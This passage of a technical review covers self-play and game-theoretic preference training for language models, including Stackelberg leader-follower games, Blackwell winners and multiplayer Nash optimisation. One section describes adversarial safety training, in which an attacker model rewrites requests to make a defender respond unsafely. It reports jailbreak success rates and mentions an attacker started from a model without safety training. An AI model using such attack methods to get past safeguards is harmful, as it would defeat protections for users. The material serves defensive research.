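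None of these rates transfers directly to language models, because the theorem assumes that each player sees the average score of every possible response in every round.

### Self-play experiments with language models

The experiments on language models mostly use negotiations and social dilemmas, not preference comparisons. They show what models learn through self-play when both players can gain, but they don't test whether the final policies are in equilibrium.

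*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) uses a negotiation game called Deal or No Deal. Two players divide a collection of books, hats and balls, and each has private values for the items. If they fail to agree, both score zero. If they agree, and the first player's items are worth X and the second's are worth Y, the first receives X + λY and the second receives Y + λX. The game is cooperative when λ is 1, partly competitive when λ is 0, and zero-sum when λ is −1.

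GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself in each round of training, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on the dialogues with above-average scores. After at most ten rounds, the best average scores were much higher, both in self-play and with people:

| Game | Self-play, before and after | With people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Partly competitive | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |

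In the zero-sum game, where theory offers the strongest guarantees for self-play, the model got better at reaching agreements with itself but did not improve against GPT-4. This is consistent with the theory, because the guarantees apply to no-regret learners and the model was instead fine-tuned on above-average dialogues.

The gains also seem to have little to do with strategy. GPT-3.5 mainly learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items. Before training, it reached a valid agreement with itself in only 6.8 per cent of games. Afterwards, it did so in 96.4 per cent of partly competitive games and 91.0 per cent of cooperative ones. In partly competitive games with people, the correlation between training rounds and scores was 0.29, but it fell to −0.04 when Liao and colleagues excluded games without a deal. Only 49 per cent of the model's partly competitive games with people ended in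 a division that neither player could improve on without making the other worse off.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models by ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play. They used three games in which each player gains by being greedy, but both do better if they both cooperate. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the other two involved dividing items, one with conversation and one without. In all three games, every model ended up greedy, even those that had cooperated at first.

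Piche and colleagues remedied this with a single final policy, using an algorithm called Advantage Alignment, which changes how strongly training reinforces each action. Training also reinforces actions that help an agent's partner if recent play has gone well for the agent, and discourages them if it has gone badly. The agent sometimes plays against older versions of itself as well. It learned to cooperate with cooperative partners and to retaliate against greedy ones. In the prisoner's dilemma it averaged 2.96 points per round against itself, compared with 1.0 without the Advantage Alignment term.

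When a prisoner's dilemma repeats indefinitely and players care enough about the future, always defecting and cooperating conditionally are both symmetric equilibria. A single policy can represent either, so the task is to steer training towards the better one. In the tie game, by contrast, no change to training could make a single policy produce the asymmetric equilibria unless the policy receives some signal about which response to give. The remedy was also not fully reliable, since two of eight training runs still became greedy and all three attempts to use the method with another model family, Olmo 3, broke down.

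In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen untrained models on one-shot games. Each model played against a copy of itself without communication and was told that its partner was the same model. A score of −1 meant the worst joint outcome, 0 the worst symmetric equilibrium, and 1 the best joint outcome. Models did worst in games that reward players for choosing *different* actions. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored below −0.5 on these games, although it did well in games where both players benefit from the same choice. In Chicken, most models scored close to zero.

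The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in games that reward different choices. Two identical policies that choose independently can't reach that score in the simplest such game, because with two actions they choose differently at most half the time, which is no better than the symmetric equilibrium. Sinishaw and colleagues say that the copies had no player index to break the tie, but their procedure queries them as Player 1 and Player 2. If the prompts showed those labels, the stronger models could have used them to take different roles.

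## Players with different roles

In some games, one player sees the other's answer before replying, has a different aim from the other, or writes requests for the other to answer. A policy that does the same thing in both roles usually can't solve such a game, but a single network often can if it is told which role it is playing, because it can then behave differently in each.

### A leader and a follower

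In the ordinary preference game, neither player sees the other's response. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) describes a game in which the players move in turn. The *leader* answers the prompt, then the *follower* reads that answer and tries to write one that annotators will prefer. The name refers to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm commits before its rival.

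Let π(y) be the probability that the leader gives response y, and ω(z|y) the probability that the follower replies z after seeing y. The leader maximises, and the follower minimises,

Σ_y π(y) [Σ_z ω(z|y) P(y,z) + β_F KL(ω(·|y)‖ω_ref(·|y))] − β_L KL(π‖π_ref).

Each player has its own penalty strength and reference policy. To solve the game, start with the follower. Its best reply to y is

ω*(z|y) ∝ ω_ref(z|y) · exp(P(z,y)/β_F).

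This depends on the leader's response but not on how often the leader gives it. The leader can therefore work out in advance how well each response will do and choose accordingly.

In the earlier cycle with unequal margins, a beats b 80 per cent of the time, b beats c 70 per cent and c beats a 60 per cent. Without penalties, the follower answers a with c, b with a, and c with b. The leader therefore wins 40 per cent of the time with a, 20 per cent with b and 30 per cent with c, so it always chooses a. Randomising protects a player only if the opponent can't see the result, and here the follower sees the leader's response before replying. A leader who used the Nash equilibrium's mixture (1/3 a, 1/6 b and 1/2 c) would win only 31.7 per cent of the time.

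Without penalties, there is always a solution in which neither player randomises. Pásztor and colleagues regard this as an advantage where users need consistent answers. However, the leader is no longer guaranteed to win at least half the time against every opponent. The two games have the same solution when one response beats every other by majority, since the leader then gives that response and the follower can do no better than repeat it.

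A policy that ignores the leader's answer can't play both parts in the cycle, because the leader always says a and the follower always replies c. The earlier copying argument for a single policy also fails, because the leader has nothing to copy, although the follower can still win half the time by repeating what it sees. The players also have different options, since the leader chooses among three responses and the follower chooses among 27 deterministic plans, one for each way of assigning a reply to a, b and c.

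### The follower as a measure of risk

With penalties, the leader's value for response y includes the penalty that the follower pays. Substituting the follower's best reply into the objective gives

v(y) = −β_F log Σ_z ω_ref(z|y) exp(−P(y,z)/β_F).

This is the entropic certainty equivalent from the earlier discussion of risk, with τ = 1/β_F, for an opponent who draws from the follower's reference policy. The adversary in that formula was hypothetical, but here it is an actual player, the follower. A weaker penalty on the follower (a smaller β_F) makes the leader more cautious.

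In the unequal cycle, with uniform references and both penalties at 0.1, the values of a, b and c to the leader are 0.477, 0.304 and 0.393, and the leader chooses them with probabilities of 62, 11 and 27 per cent. The published proof that the solution is unique leaves the follower's penalty out of the leader's value, which would raise the probability of a to 67 per cent. The solution is unique either way, but only the calculation that includes this penalty solves the stated objective.

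### Training the two roles

The algorithm, StackelbergGDA, takes gradient steps for both players at once, upwards for the leader and downwards for the follower. The follower's steps are larger, so it adapts before the leader has moved far. Pásztor and colleagues cite a guarantee that the average policies converge in about 1/ε² steps. They leave open whether the last iterate converges.

A different update settles that question for small games. If the follower applies INPO's update separately for each response y it might see, its win rates never change, because P(z,y) is fixed once y is known. The error in its logits is therefore multiplied by 1 − ηβ_F in every round, whatever the leader does. Once the follower has converged, the leader also faces fixed values and converges in the same way.

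Language models complicate this because the roles share weights. To save memory, Pásztor and colleagues train one network with two prompt formats. As leader, the network receives only the user's request. As follower, it receives the request, the leader's answer and an instruction to improve it. Each training step samples one response of each kind and asks a preference model to compare them. A coefficient κ gives the follower's part of the loss more weight, in place of a larger step size. (The printed loss subtracts the follower's penalty where it should add it. As written, it would reward the follower for moving away from its reference.)

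The first experiments used the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and HelpSteer2, a set of 11,826 dialogues that people rated on five qualities, including helpfulness and verbosity. The preference model treated each quality as a separate annotator. When the researchers compared 20 responses to each validation prompt, 57 per cent of the prompts had at least one cycle. The five underlying models picked the better response only 59 to 78 per cent of the time, so some cycles may reflect their errors.

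The leader's answers roughly tied with those of a policy trained by Nash-MD, winning 50.3 per cent of the time. They beat a reward-trained policy 61.3 per cent of the time and the original model 73.4 per cent. The follower did better, winning 59.4 per cent of the time against Nash-MD, 65.6 per cent against the reward-trained policy and 80.0 per cent against the original model, but each of its answers takes two generations instead of one.

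Generating a second answer does not help by itself. The researchers gave every model the follower's instruction and asked it to improve every other model's answers. The table shows the percentage of the time the preference model favoured the new answer.

| Model asked to improve | Original model's answer | Reward-trained | Nash-MD | Stackelberg leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.9 | 44.3 | 36.3 | 36.2 |
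| Reward-trained | 53.4 | 40.3 | 36.9 | 36.0 |
| Nash-MD | 70.8 | 60.0 | 49.3 | 47.6 |
| Stackelberg follower | 80.3 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 60.6 |

Only the trained follower improved every model's answers, including those of models that weren't used in its training. The same preference model provided the training signal and scored the results, so the figures don't show that people would also find the answers better.

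The researchers also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 8.8 per cent to 35.0 per cent as leader and 44.6 per cent as follower. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, it scored 71.7 as leader but only 61.9 as follower. The untrained model scored 67.5, but only 59.9 with the follower's prompt, so training did not cause the follower's low score.

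A follower can also help a user whose tastes differ from the population's. Suppose annotators are split equally among the three rankings of the original cycle, and a user with one of those rankings keeps asking for another answer. Independent draws from the Nash mixture include the user's favourite within two attempts 56 per cent of the time, and within three attempts 70 per cent of the time. If the follower instead replies to each previous answer, these figures rise to 67 and 100 per cent, because each reply moves one step around the cycle. The improvement depends on the cycle. If there are only two responses, a and b, and 60 per cent of annotators prefer a, an unpenalised follower repeats a forever, and the 40 per cent who prefer b never see it.

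### An opponent with several criteria

Players can also differ in their aims, even when they choose from the same responses. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, ask annotators to compare options on several criteria separately. They illustrate the need for this with two driving policies, A, which favours comfort, and B, which favours speed. Overall, 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, yet a majority prefer an even mixture of the two to either one alone. That can't happen if a mixture's overall win rate is the average of its parts' win rates, as the preference game assumes.

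Their alternative makes that assumption only within each criterion. A developer chooses a *target set* of acceptable scores, such as winning at least 40 per cent of comparisons on every criterion. The opponent then picks the policy that pushes the scores furthest from the target. The *Blackwell winner*, named after the mathematician David Blackwell, is the policy that keeps the largest such distance as small as possible:

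min over π, max over π′, of distance(P(π,π′), S).

Here P(π,π′) is the list of π's win rates on the criteria, and S is the target set.

Suppose A beats B 80 per cent of the time on comfort, B beats A 80 per cent of the time on speed, and the target win rate is 40 per cent on both. If the policy uses A with probability p and the opponent uses it with probability q, the policy wins 0.5 + 0.3(p − q) of the time on comfort and 0.5 − 0.3(p − q) on speed. Its worst shortfall is 0.3|p − q| − 0.1, or zero if that is negative. The policy therefore does best by matching its opponent, while the opponent does best by differing from it, as in matching pennies. With p = 1/2, the shortfall is at most 0.05, and any other p allows a larger one.

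Self-play can't find this answer, because any policy wins exactly half the time on every criterion against a copy of itself. Every policy therefore meets the target in self-play, which gives no signal for improving it. The order of play also matters. The Blackwell winner commits first, like the leader in the previous game. If the opponent had to commit first, the policy could copy it and have no shortfall.

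With a single criterion and a target of at least one half, the Blackwell winner is the ordinary equilibrium policy, so self-play works again. It also works if the developer combines the criteria into one weighted average, because the combined win rates still sum to one. But Bhatia and colleagues prove that weighting sometimes can't reproduce the Blackwell winner. In the example, a weight above one half on comfort selects A, a weight below one half selects B, and equal weights make every policy tie, so no weights single out the even mixture.

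Whether people prefer a Blackwell winner depends on the target set. In a study of simulated driving, 50 people compared five policies, and one of them, C, won both overall and under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried. The researchers then computed Blackwell winners for two target sets chosen in advance, and 41 people compared these mixtures with the original policies. One mixture beat C with 66 per cent of the vote, and the other lost to C with 29 per cent. The reported p-value for the win is 0.03, but it is not corrected for testing two mixtures. The simulated car also switched between policies during each drive, so people experienced the mixture as a blend. Someone reading one sampled response from a language model would see the output of only one policy in the mixture.

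### A shared network is not a shared policy

One network can hold both players' policies if its prompt states which role it has. The theory behind this dates from around 1950, when John von Neumann and the team of David Gale, Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker studied ways to turn any two-player zero-sum game into a symmetric one.

The simplest way is to draw the roles at random. Before the draw, each player chooses a plan (r, s), where r says how to play the first role and s how to play the second. Let u be the first role's payoff, and let the second role receive 1 − u. Against an opponent with plan (r′, s′), a player receives on average

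½[u(r,s′) + 1 − u(r′,s)].

The win rates of any two plans against each other add up to one, so the new game is symmetric and constant-sum. The results for preference games then apply to plans, so some plan is in equilibrium with itself, and no pair of different plans does better. In the leader-follower cycle, the plan is to answer a as leader and, as follower, to reply c to a, a to b and b to c. Against itself, this plan wins 40 per cent of the time as leader and 60 per cent as follower, averaging one half.

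The construction also works for general-sum games, as Griesmer and colleagues showed for two players. *A partial proof of Nash's Theorem via exchangeable equilibria* (2010) uses a version in which each player plays every role at once and adds up the payoffs. With random roles, a plan is in equilibrium with itself exactly when its two parts are in equilibrium in the original game. This removes one limit on single-policy training. For example, in the earlier game where ties earn nothing, a network that receives its role as input can represent both asymmetric equilibria.

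Role labels let one policy represent an equilibrium, but training may still fail to find it. If the network could adjust each role's probabilities independently, training it against itself would be the same as running a joint method with two policies, and would have the same convergence problems. In matching pennies, for instance, role labels give the policy a training signal it otherwise lacks, but plain self-play then makes the two roles' strategies cycle. General-sum games may have several equilibria, and the labels don't determine which one training reaches.

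*Complexity Aspects of Fundamental Questions in Polynomial Optimization* (2020) also gives examples in which a nearly perfect equilibrium of a symmetrised game translates into a poor one in the original. In one construction, players choose their role instead of drawing it at random. If they rarely choose a role, mistakes in that role reduce their payoff only slightly in the symmetrised game but can reduce it greatly in the original. A fair draw limits this problem, because if no plan gains more than ε against the current one, neither role can gain more than 2ε in the original game. That bound does not hold for a training run in which one role supplies only a few per cent of the data, where a low average loss can hide poor play in the rarer role.

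Real networks also can't adjust the roles independently, because an update that improves one role changes weights that the other role uses. The theory of random roles doesn't cover this interference.

### One model or two in safety training

Safety training comes closest to a test. An attacker rewrites requests, trying to make a defender respond badly, and the defender learns to respond well. The defender should refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones, so the attacker rewrites both kinds. Like the follower, the defender sees what the attacker wrote before it replies.

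In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train one network as both attacker and defender, a method they call Self-RedTeam. The core of the game is zero-sum, so the attacker loses whatever the defender gains for a safe and suitable response. Both roles also earn points for using the required format, and the attacker earns points for preserving the original request's intent. The theory still holds with the attacker's extra points because they depend only on what the attacker wrote. Subtracting them from the defender's score restores the constant sum without changing any of the defender's choices. This argument applies less cleanly to the defender's format points, because the attacker may be able to affect them.

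Liu and colleagues prove that, in an equilibrium of the zero-sum game, the defender responds safely to every request. They do not claim that training reaches an equilibrium. The proof treats the defender's reply to each request as fixed, whereas a language model samples its replies. If the defender samples, the argument guarantees only that the average score for each request is at least zero. If unsafe replies score −1 and the best safe replies score 1, a defender could meet that condition and still reply unsafely up to half the time to requests the attacker never makes.

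Sharing a network required Liu and colleagues to measure each role's scores against that role's own average, a precaution they call critical. Suppose the defender wins 90 per cent of games, and a win scores 1 and a loss −1. Measured against the joint average of zero, almost everything the attacker writes looks bad and almost everything the defender writes looks good. These errors cancel over many samples, but in a single batch they can obscure the useful signal. Measured against the attacker's own average of −0.8, a loss is only 0.2 below average, while a win is 1.8 above it.

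With this precaution, the shared model improved in the defender's role. For Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of adversarial prompts from HarmBench, a standard safety test, fell from 13.1 to 6.4 per cent. A defender trained alone on fixed prompts, with the same supplementary data, reached 8.4 per cent. The shared model continued to help with about 96 per cent of harmless requests on another test, XSTest. These results support training against an adapting attacker, but they don't show whether two networks would have done better.

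In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) present AdvGame, a method that trains separate attacker and defender models. They argue that sharing parameters entangles the players' opposing objectives, and that a model able to write harmful requests when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. They also reject the zero-sum payoff, because it lets the attacker win by making the defender produce gibberish. In AdvGame, the attacker succeeds only if the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful, so gibberish counts against both players.

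Paulus and colleagues argue that their game has a unique equilibrium, much as in the leader and follower case. The defender has one best reply to each request, and the attacker has one best policy given those replies. But the best reply in their argument depends on the original request and on whether it was harmful, and the defender sees neither. If the attacker could write the same text for both harmful and harmless requests, the defender's best reply would depend on how often it did so. The two policies would then have to be solved for together, and the argument for uniqueness would fail.

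Their experiments include a comparison with Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of adversarial prompts that succeeded on three tests, so lower is better.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam, one shared model | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame with numerical rewards (GRPO) | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
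| AdvGame with preferences (DPO) | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| – attacker not trained to succeed | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| – judge scores each response alone | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| – no averaged model | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The preference version of AdvGame is far ahead of Self-RedTeam, but most of that lead may not come from using two models. The version with numerical rewards, which is the closest match to Self-RedTeam, is only 1.9 points better on HarmBench, though it is well ahead on WildJailbreak. It also has different payoffs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing one model. Some of the lead may instead come from how AdvGame generates its training responses, which is normally from a moving average of each model's past weights. Without that average (last row), two separate models did worse than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and WildJailbreak.

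The methods also differed in compute and judge size. AdvGame ran on 16 GPUs for up to 48 hours, with a 32-billion-parameter judge in the Qwen experiments. Self-RedTeam ran on four GPUs of the same type for two to four hours, with a 7-billion-parameter judge.

On Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame was again safer on HarmBench (7.4 per cent against 14.9), but Self-RedTeam was safer on DAN (32.3 against 42.0). Both models helped with only about 70 per cent of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, compared with 98.8 per cent for the original Llama model, though Liu and colleagues report 93.6 per cent for their own Self-RedTeam version. Paulus and colleagues trained the Self-RedTeam model themselves from the public code and used a different judge, so their results may understate Self-RedTeam's performance.

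The Llama experiments do show one practical advantage of separate models, which is that the attacker and defender can start from different weights. The standard Llama refuses to play the attacker, so Paulus and colleagues started the attacker from a version without safety training and the defender from the standard one.

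## More than two players

In a two-player constant-sum game, equilibria are interchangeable, and an equilibrium policy guarantees at least its equilibrium payoff against any opponent. With three or more players, neither property holds in general. A symmetric game still has an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same policy, because Nash's theorem covers any number of players. If the game is also constant-sum, each of the n players gets 1/n of the total at that equilibrium. But other equilibria may exist, and a player who follows one equilibrium can do badly when the others follow a different one.

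### Why a constant sum says less about three players

Any two-player game becomes constant-sum if we add a third player who makes no choices and receives whatever payoff keeps the total constant. In the earlier game, A beats B 70 per cent of the time and a tie earns nothing, so we can give the third player one point whenever the other two tie. The three payoffs now add up to one, but the original players have the same three equilibria with the same payoffs as before. Anything that can go wrong in a two-player general-sum game can therefore also go wrong in a three-player constant-sum game.

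This three-player game isn't symmetric, but the same problem can arise in symmetric games. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a majority vote in which each of three players picks 0 or 1. If all three agree, they all score 0. Otherwise the two in the majority gain 1/2 each and the third player loses 1. All three picking 0 is an equilibrium, and so is all three picking 1, but a player who picks 0 while the other two pick 1 loses a point every round. Randomising helps only partly. If a player picks 0 with probability α, its average score is −α against two opponents who pick 1 and −(1 − α) against two who pick 0, so no policy can guarantee an average above −1/2.

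Averaging the policies from a training run can also fail with more than two players. *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (MacQueen, 2023) shows that in a two-player zero-sum game, each player's average policy is within 2ε of equilibrium if the joint record of play is within ε of a coarse correlated equilibrium. In the majority vote, suppose all three players picked 0 in 70 per cent of rounds and all picked 1 in the rest. None of them has any regret, since always picking 0 would have lowered their score by 0.3 points per round and always picking 1 would have lowered it by 0.7. But if each player uses their average policy, independently picking 0 with probability 0.7, any of them could gain 0.12 points per round by always picking 0.

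### Securing an equal share

Ge and colleagues ask whether a player can still secure an *equal share*, meaning an average payoff of at least C/n in a symmetric game with n players and a total payoff of C. They set C to zero, so an equal share means not losing on average.

If all the opponents use the same policy, a player that copies it earns exactly an equal share, by symmetry. But the player has to know or learn that policy, because the majority vote shows that no fixed policy is safe against every group of identical opponents. If the opponents use different policies, the player may not get an equal share even if it knows them. In a reversed majority vote, the odd one out gains a point and the other two lose 1/2 each. When one opponent picks 0 and the other picks 1, the third player is in the majority whatever it does, so it loses 1/2. Ge and colleagues therefore assume that all opponents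 share one policy, and that this policy changes slowly enough for a learner to follow it.

Playing random opponents on a large gaming platform gives a player nearly the same expected payoff as playing opponents who all share one policy. If a platform has N users and seats n of them at random, a player's expected payoff is within 2(n − 2)²/N of what it would be if every opponent used the average policy of all the users. For four-player mahjong with 10,000 users, the difference is at most 0.0008 on a scale from −1 to 1.

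The proposed method runs Hedge, the multiplicative weights algorithm, against the opponents' actual play instead of copies of the learner. The learner must know the rules and, after each round, see what the others played. When the opponents are fixed and A actions are available, the learner's average payoff after T rounds falls short of an equal share by at most an amount of order √(log A / T), with high probability.

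When the opponents adapt, the guarantee depends on V, which measures how much the learner's payoffs shift in total over the run. An adaptive version of Hedge earns, on average, within about (V/T)^(1/3) of what it would earn by playing the best response in every round, ignoring constants and logarithms. Copying another player's previous move earns, on average, at least an equal share minus (V + 1)/T. With V = 100 and T = 10,000, the two gaps are about 0.22 and 0.01. Copying is the better way to avoid losing when opponents change quickly, but it can't exploit their mistakes.

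Ge and colleagues compared Hedge with three forms of self-play modelled on earlier systems for games such as poker and mahjong. One started from scratch, another started from the opponents' policy, and the third also started from that policy but was penalised for moving away from it.

In the majority vote, the opponents picked 1 with probability 0.51. Always picking 1 then earns 0.0098 per round, and always picking 0 loses 0.0102. Hedge settled on 1 in all 100 runs, while the self-play versions settled on 0 in 42 to 52 per cent of theirs. Self-play moves towards whichever choice is more common among its own copies, and a starting point of 49 to 51 is so close to the boundary that sampling noise can determine the outcome.

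The other test was the Switch Dominance Game, in which 30 players choose A, B or C. If more than 20 per cent choose A, then B beats A and A beats C. Otherwise, C beats B and B beats A. The opponents chose A 39.9 per cent of the time, B 60 per cent and C 0.1 per cent, so B was almost always the best choice. Hedge learned to choose B and averaged 1.00. Every self-play version ended up always choosing C and averaged −12.67, even when it started from the opponents' own policy. In self-play, all the copies moved from A to B, so the share choosing A fell below 20 per cent and C became the winning choice. All players choosing C is an equilibrium, but the real opponents never moved to it.

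These games were chosen to make self-play fail, the opponents never changed, and every method that needed the opponents' policy received the exact policy. Self-play has produced expert systems for six-player poker and four-player mahjong, so the results show that self-play has no general guarantee with several opponents, but not that it usually fails. Hedge's policy isn't safe either, because if both opponents in the majority vote switched to 0, Hedge would lose a full point per round until it adapted.

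### Preference training against a population

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of several opponents to language models. Their method, MNPO, trains a policy against a population of opponents, which can include past versions of the policy. They argue that a single opponent makes training oscillate and explore too narrowly, and that real preferences come from many annotators and criteria. They presented the work at ICLR in 2026.

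The paper describes the payoff in two ways. In words, each policy maximises its average win rate against the other n − 1 policies:

(1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} P(πᵢ ≻ πⱼ).

The formal definition instead uses the probability that one response is preferred to the whole group of rival responses, so n identical policies each win 1/n of the time. In both versions a policy also pays β times its own KL divergence from the reference. The theoretical update uses average win rates:

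πᵢ,new(a) ∝ [Π_{j≠i} πⱼ(a)]^(1/(n−1)) · exp(η · average over j≠i of P(a ≻ πⱼ)).

If all players start with the same policy, their policies stay identical. The product is then the current policy, and the average is the win rate against it, so each of the n players makes the same multiplicative weights update as one self-playing policy.

### With average win rates, the extra players change nothing

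The equivalence also holds for the equilibrium itself. The following derivation is a direct calculation. Suppose everyone else uses π*. A player who uses π then has an average win rate of

(1/(n − 1)) · (n − 1) · P(π ≻ π*) = P(π ≻ π*).

This is its win rate in the two-player game, so a change of policy raises the payoff in one game exactly when it does in the other. It is therefore an equilibrium for everyone to play a given policy exactly when it is a symmetric equilibrium for two players to play it. A KL penalty doesn't change this result, because it adds the same term to the payoffs in both games.

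With a KL penalty, there is also no other equilibrium in which the players use different policies. The two-player uniqueness proof extends to n players, with one term for every ordered pair of players. The term for players i and j cancels the term for j and i by antisymmetry, so the divergence between any two equilibria is zero.

The averaged game also avoids the problems of the majority vote. Without a penalty, π* wins at least half the time against each opponent separately, so it also does on average, even if the others work together. Averaging policies over a training run works too, because each player's payoff is a sum of two-player contests, which makes this a *polymatrix game*. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) proves, for a class of such games with one or more stages, that each player's average policy is part of an equilibrium if the joint record of play is a coarse correlated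 equilibrium.

### Beating the whole group is a different game

The equivalence fails for the paper's formal payoff. Suppose 40 per cent of annotators like response a best, 40 per cent like b best and 20 per cent like c best. Those who like a or b best put c second, and those who like c best split evenly between a and b for second place. Then c beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, so every player always answers c in both the two-player game and the averaged game.

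Now let three players answer at once, with each annotator picking a single favourite and choosing at random between identical responses. If all three answer c, each wins a third of the time. A player who switches to a wins 40 per cent, so answering c is no longer an equilibrium. In a symmetric equilibrium of the new game, each player answers c half the time and a and b a quarter of the time each. To check c, consider the possible pairs of opposing responses:

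| Opponents' responses | Probability | Win rate of c |
|---|---|---|
| Both c | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| One c, one a or b | 1/2 | 0.30 |
| Both a, or both b | 1/8 | 0.60 |
| One a, one b | 1/8 | 0.20 |

The average is 1/3, and the same calculation gives 1/3 for a and b. This policy doesn't guarantee an equal share against opponents who deviate. If one opponent always answers a and the other always answers b, the third player wins at most 25 per cent of the time, whatever it answers.

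The group payoff makes sense if users see several models' answers side by side and pick one. It favours responses that some people like best over those that most people find acceptable, so it is a poor aim for a model whose answer is the only one users see.

Even when a single score explains all preferences, the group payoff changes the effect of the KL penalty. Wu and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to groups by making a response's chance of winning proportional to the exponential of its score. In the earlier example, with P(a,b) = 0.8, a uniform reference and β = 0.3, the two-player equilibrium puts probability 0.731 on response a. With the group payoff, this falls to 0.701 for three players and about 0.58 for ten. Wins become rarer as the group grows, so the gap in payoff between good and bad responses shrinks while the penalty stays the same.

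### What past versions of the policy do

The language-model version of MNPO draws both responses in each pair from the current policy. Past versions enter only through the loss, which compares the new policy with a weighted combination of them. In terms of exact updates, this amounts to

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ Π_j π_{t−j}(a)^(λⱼ) · exp(η w_t(a)),

where λⱼ is the weight on the policy from j rounds ago and w_t(a) is still the win rate against the current policy alone. The past versions are therefore anchors, much like the reference policy in INPO, and never supply a rival response. Wu and colleagues classify INPO itself as a three-player method, because they count the current policy and the reference as opponents.

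Anchoring to past versions can improve the dynamics without changing the equilibrium. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example with η = 0.5, plain self-play spiralled away from the equilibrium by about 1.0 per cent per round. Splitting the weight evenly between the current and previous policies slows this outward spiral to about 0.16 per cent per round. Splitting it evenly between the current policy and the one from two rounds earlier makes the policy spiral inwards, but by only about 0.13 per cent per round, compared with 1.1 per cent for the optimistic update.

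Wu and colleagues also say that a population reduces the variance of the gradient. Comparing each response with more alternatives would reduce the variance, but those alternatives could equally be extra samples from one policy. In their implementation, the past versions of the policy add no comparisons.

### Benchmark results

The experiments trained Gemma-2-9B-it for three rounds, with the reward model ArmoRM choosing the better response. GPT-5-mini judged the results.

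| Method | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNPO | 52.26 | 57.27 | 7.03 |
| INPO | 48.03 | 56.09 | 6.95 |
| DPO | 45.63 | 54.35 | 6.87 |
| Starting model | 44.97 | 50.15 | 6.49 |
| SPPO | 43.89 | 55.97 | 6.86 |

MNPO scores highest on all three benchmarks but has a clear lead only on Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard gave odd results in this set-up, since GPT-5 scored 41.42, below the 9-billion-parameter starting model. The table has one score per method and no error ranges. Wu and colleagues tuned η and the weights on past policies for MNPO but ran INPO with its published settings, so tuning may account for part of the gain.

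MNPO also had the highest average on mathematics and coding, 48.10 against 47.33 for SPPO. But it solved one of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition (3.33 per cent), while every other preference-trained model solved none. If it had missed that problem, SPPO's average would be slightly higher.

ArmoRM gives each response a score, so the training preferences contained no cycles. The experiments therefore can't show whether a population helps with the cyclic preferences that motivate the method.

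### Opponents with different judges

Extra players can change the equilibrium if each has its own preference model. A summary of *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* on the Paper Notes website describes a variant with this setup, HT-MNPO, which uses three reward models. The game is then general-sum and the convergence guarantee no longer applies. The summary reports that the policy paired with the Athene reward model scored 59.64 on AlpacaEval and 51.17 on Arena-Hard, which is better than ordinary MNPO on one benchmark and worse on the other. The extra reward models may be better judges than ArmoRM, which would raise scores even without a multiplayer game.

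If each judge assigns scores, the players also have little strategic effect on each other. The response that a judge scores highest wins at least as often as any other, whatever the opponents do, so without a KL penalty each player can always give that response. This produces a separate specialist for each judge. To get one policy that balances the judges, a developer can average their preference matrices. The averaged matrix still satisfies P(a,b) + P(b,a) = 1, so a single self-playing policy is enough again.
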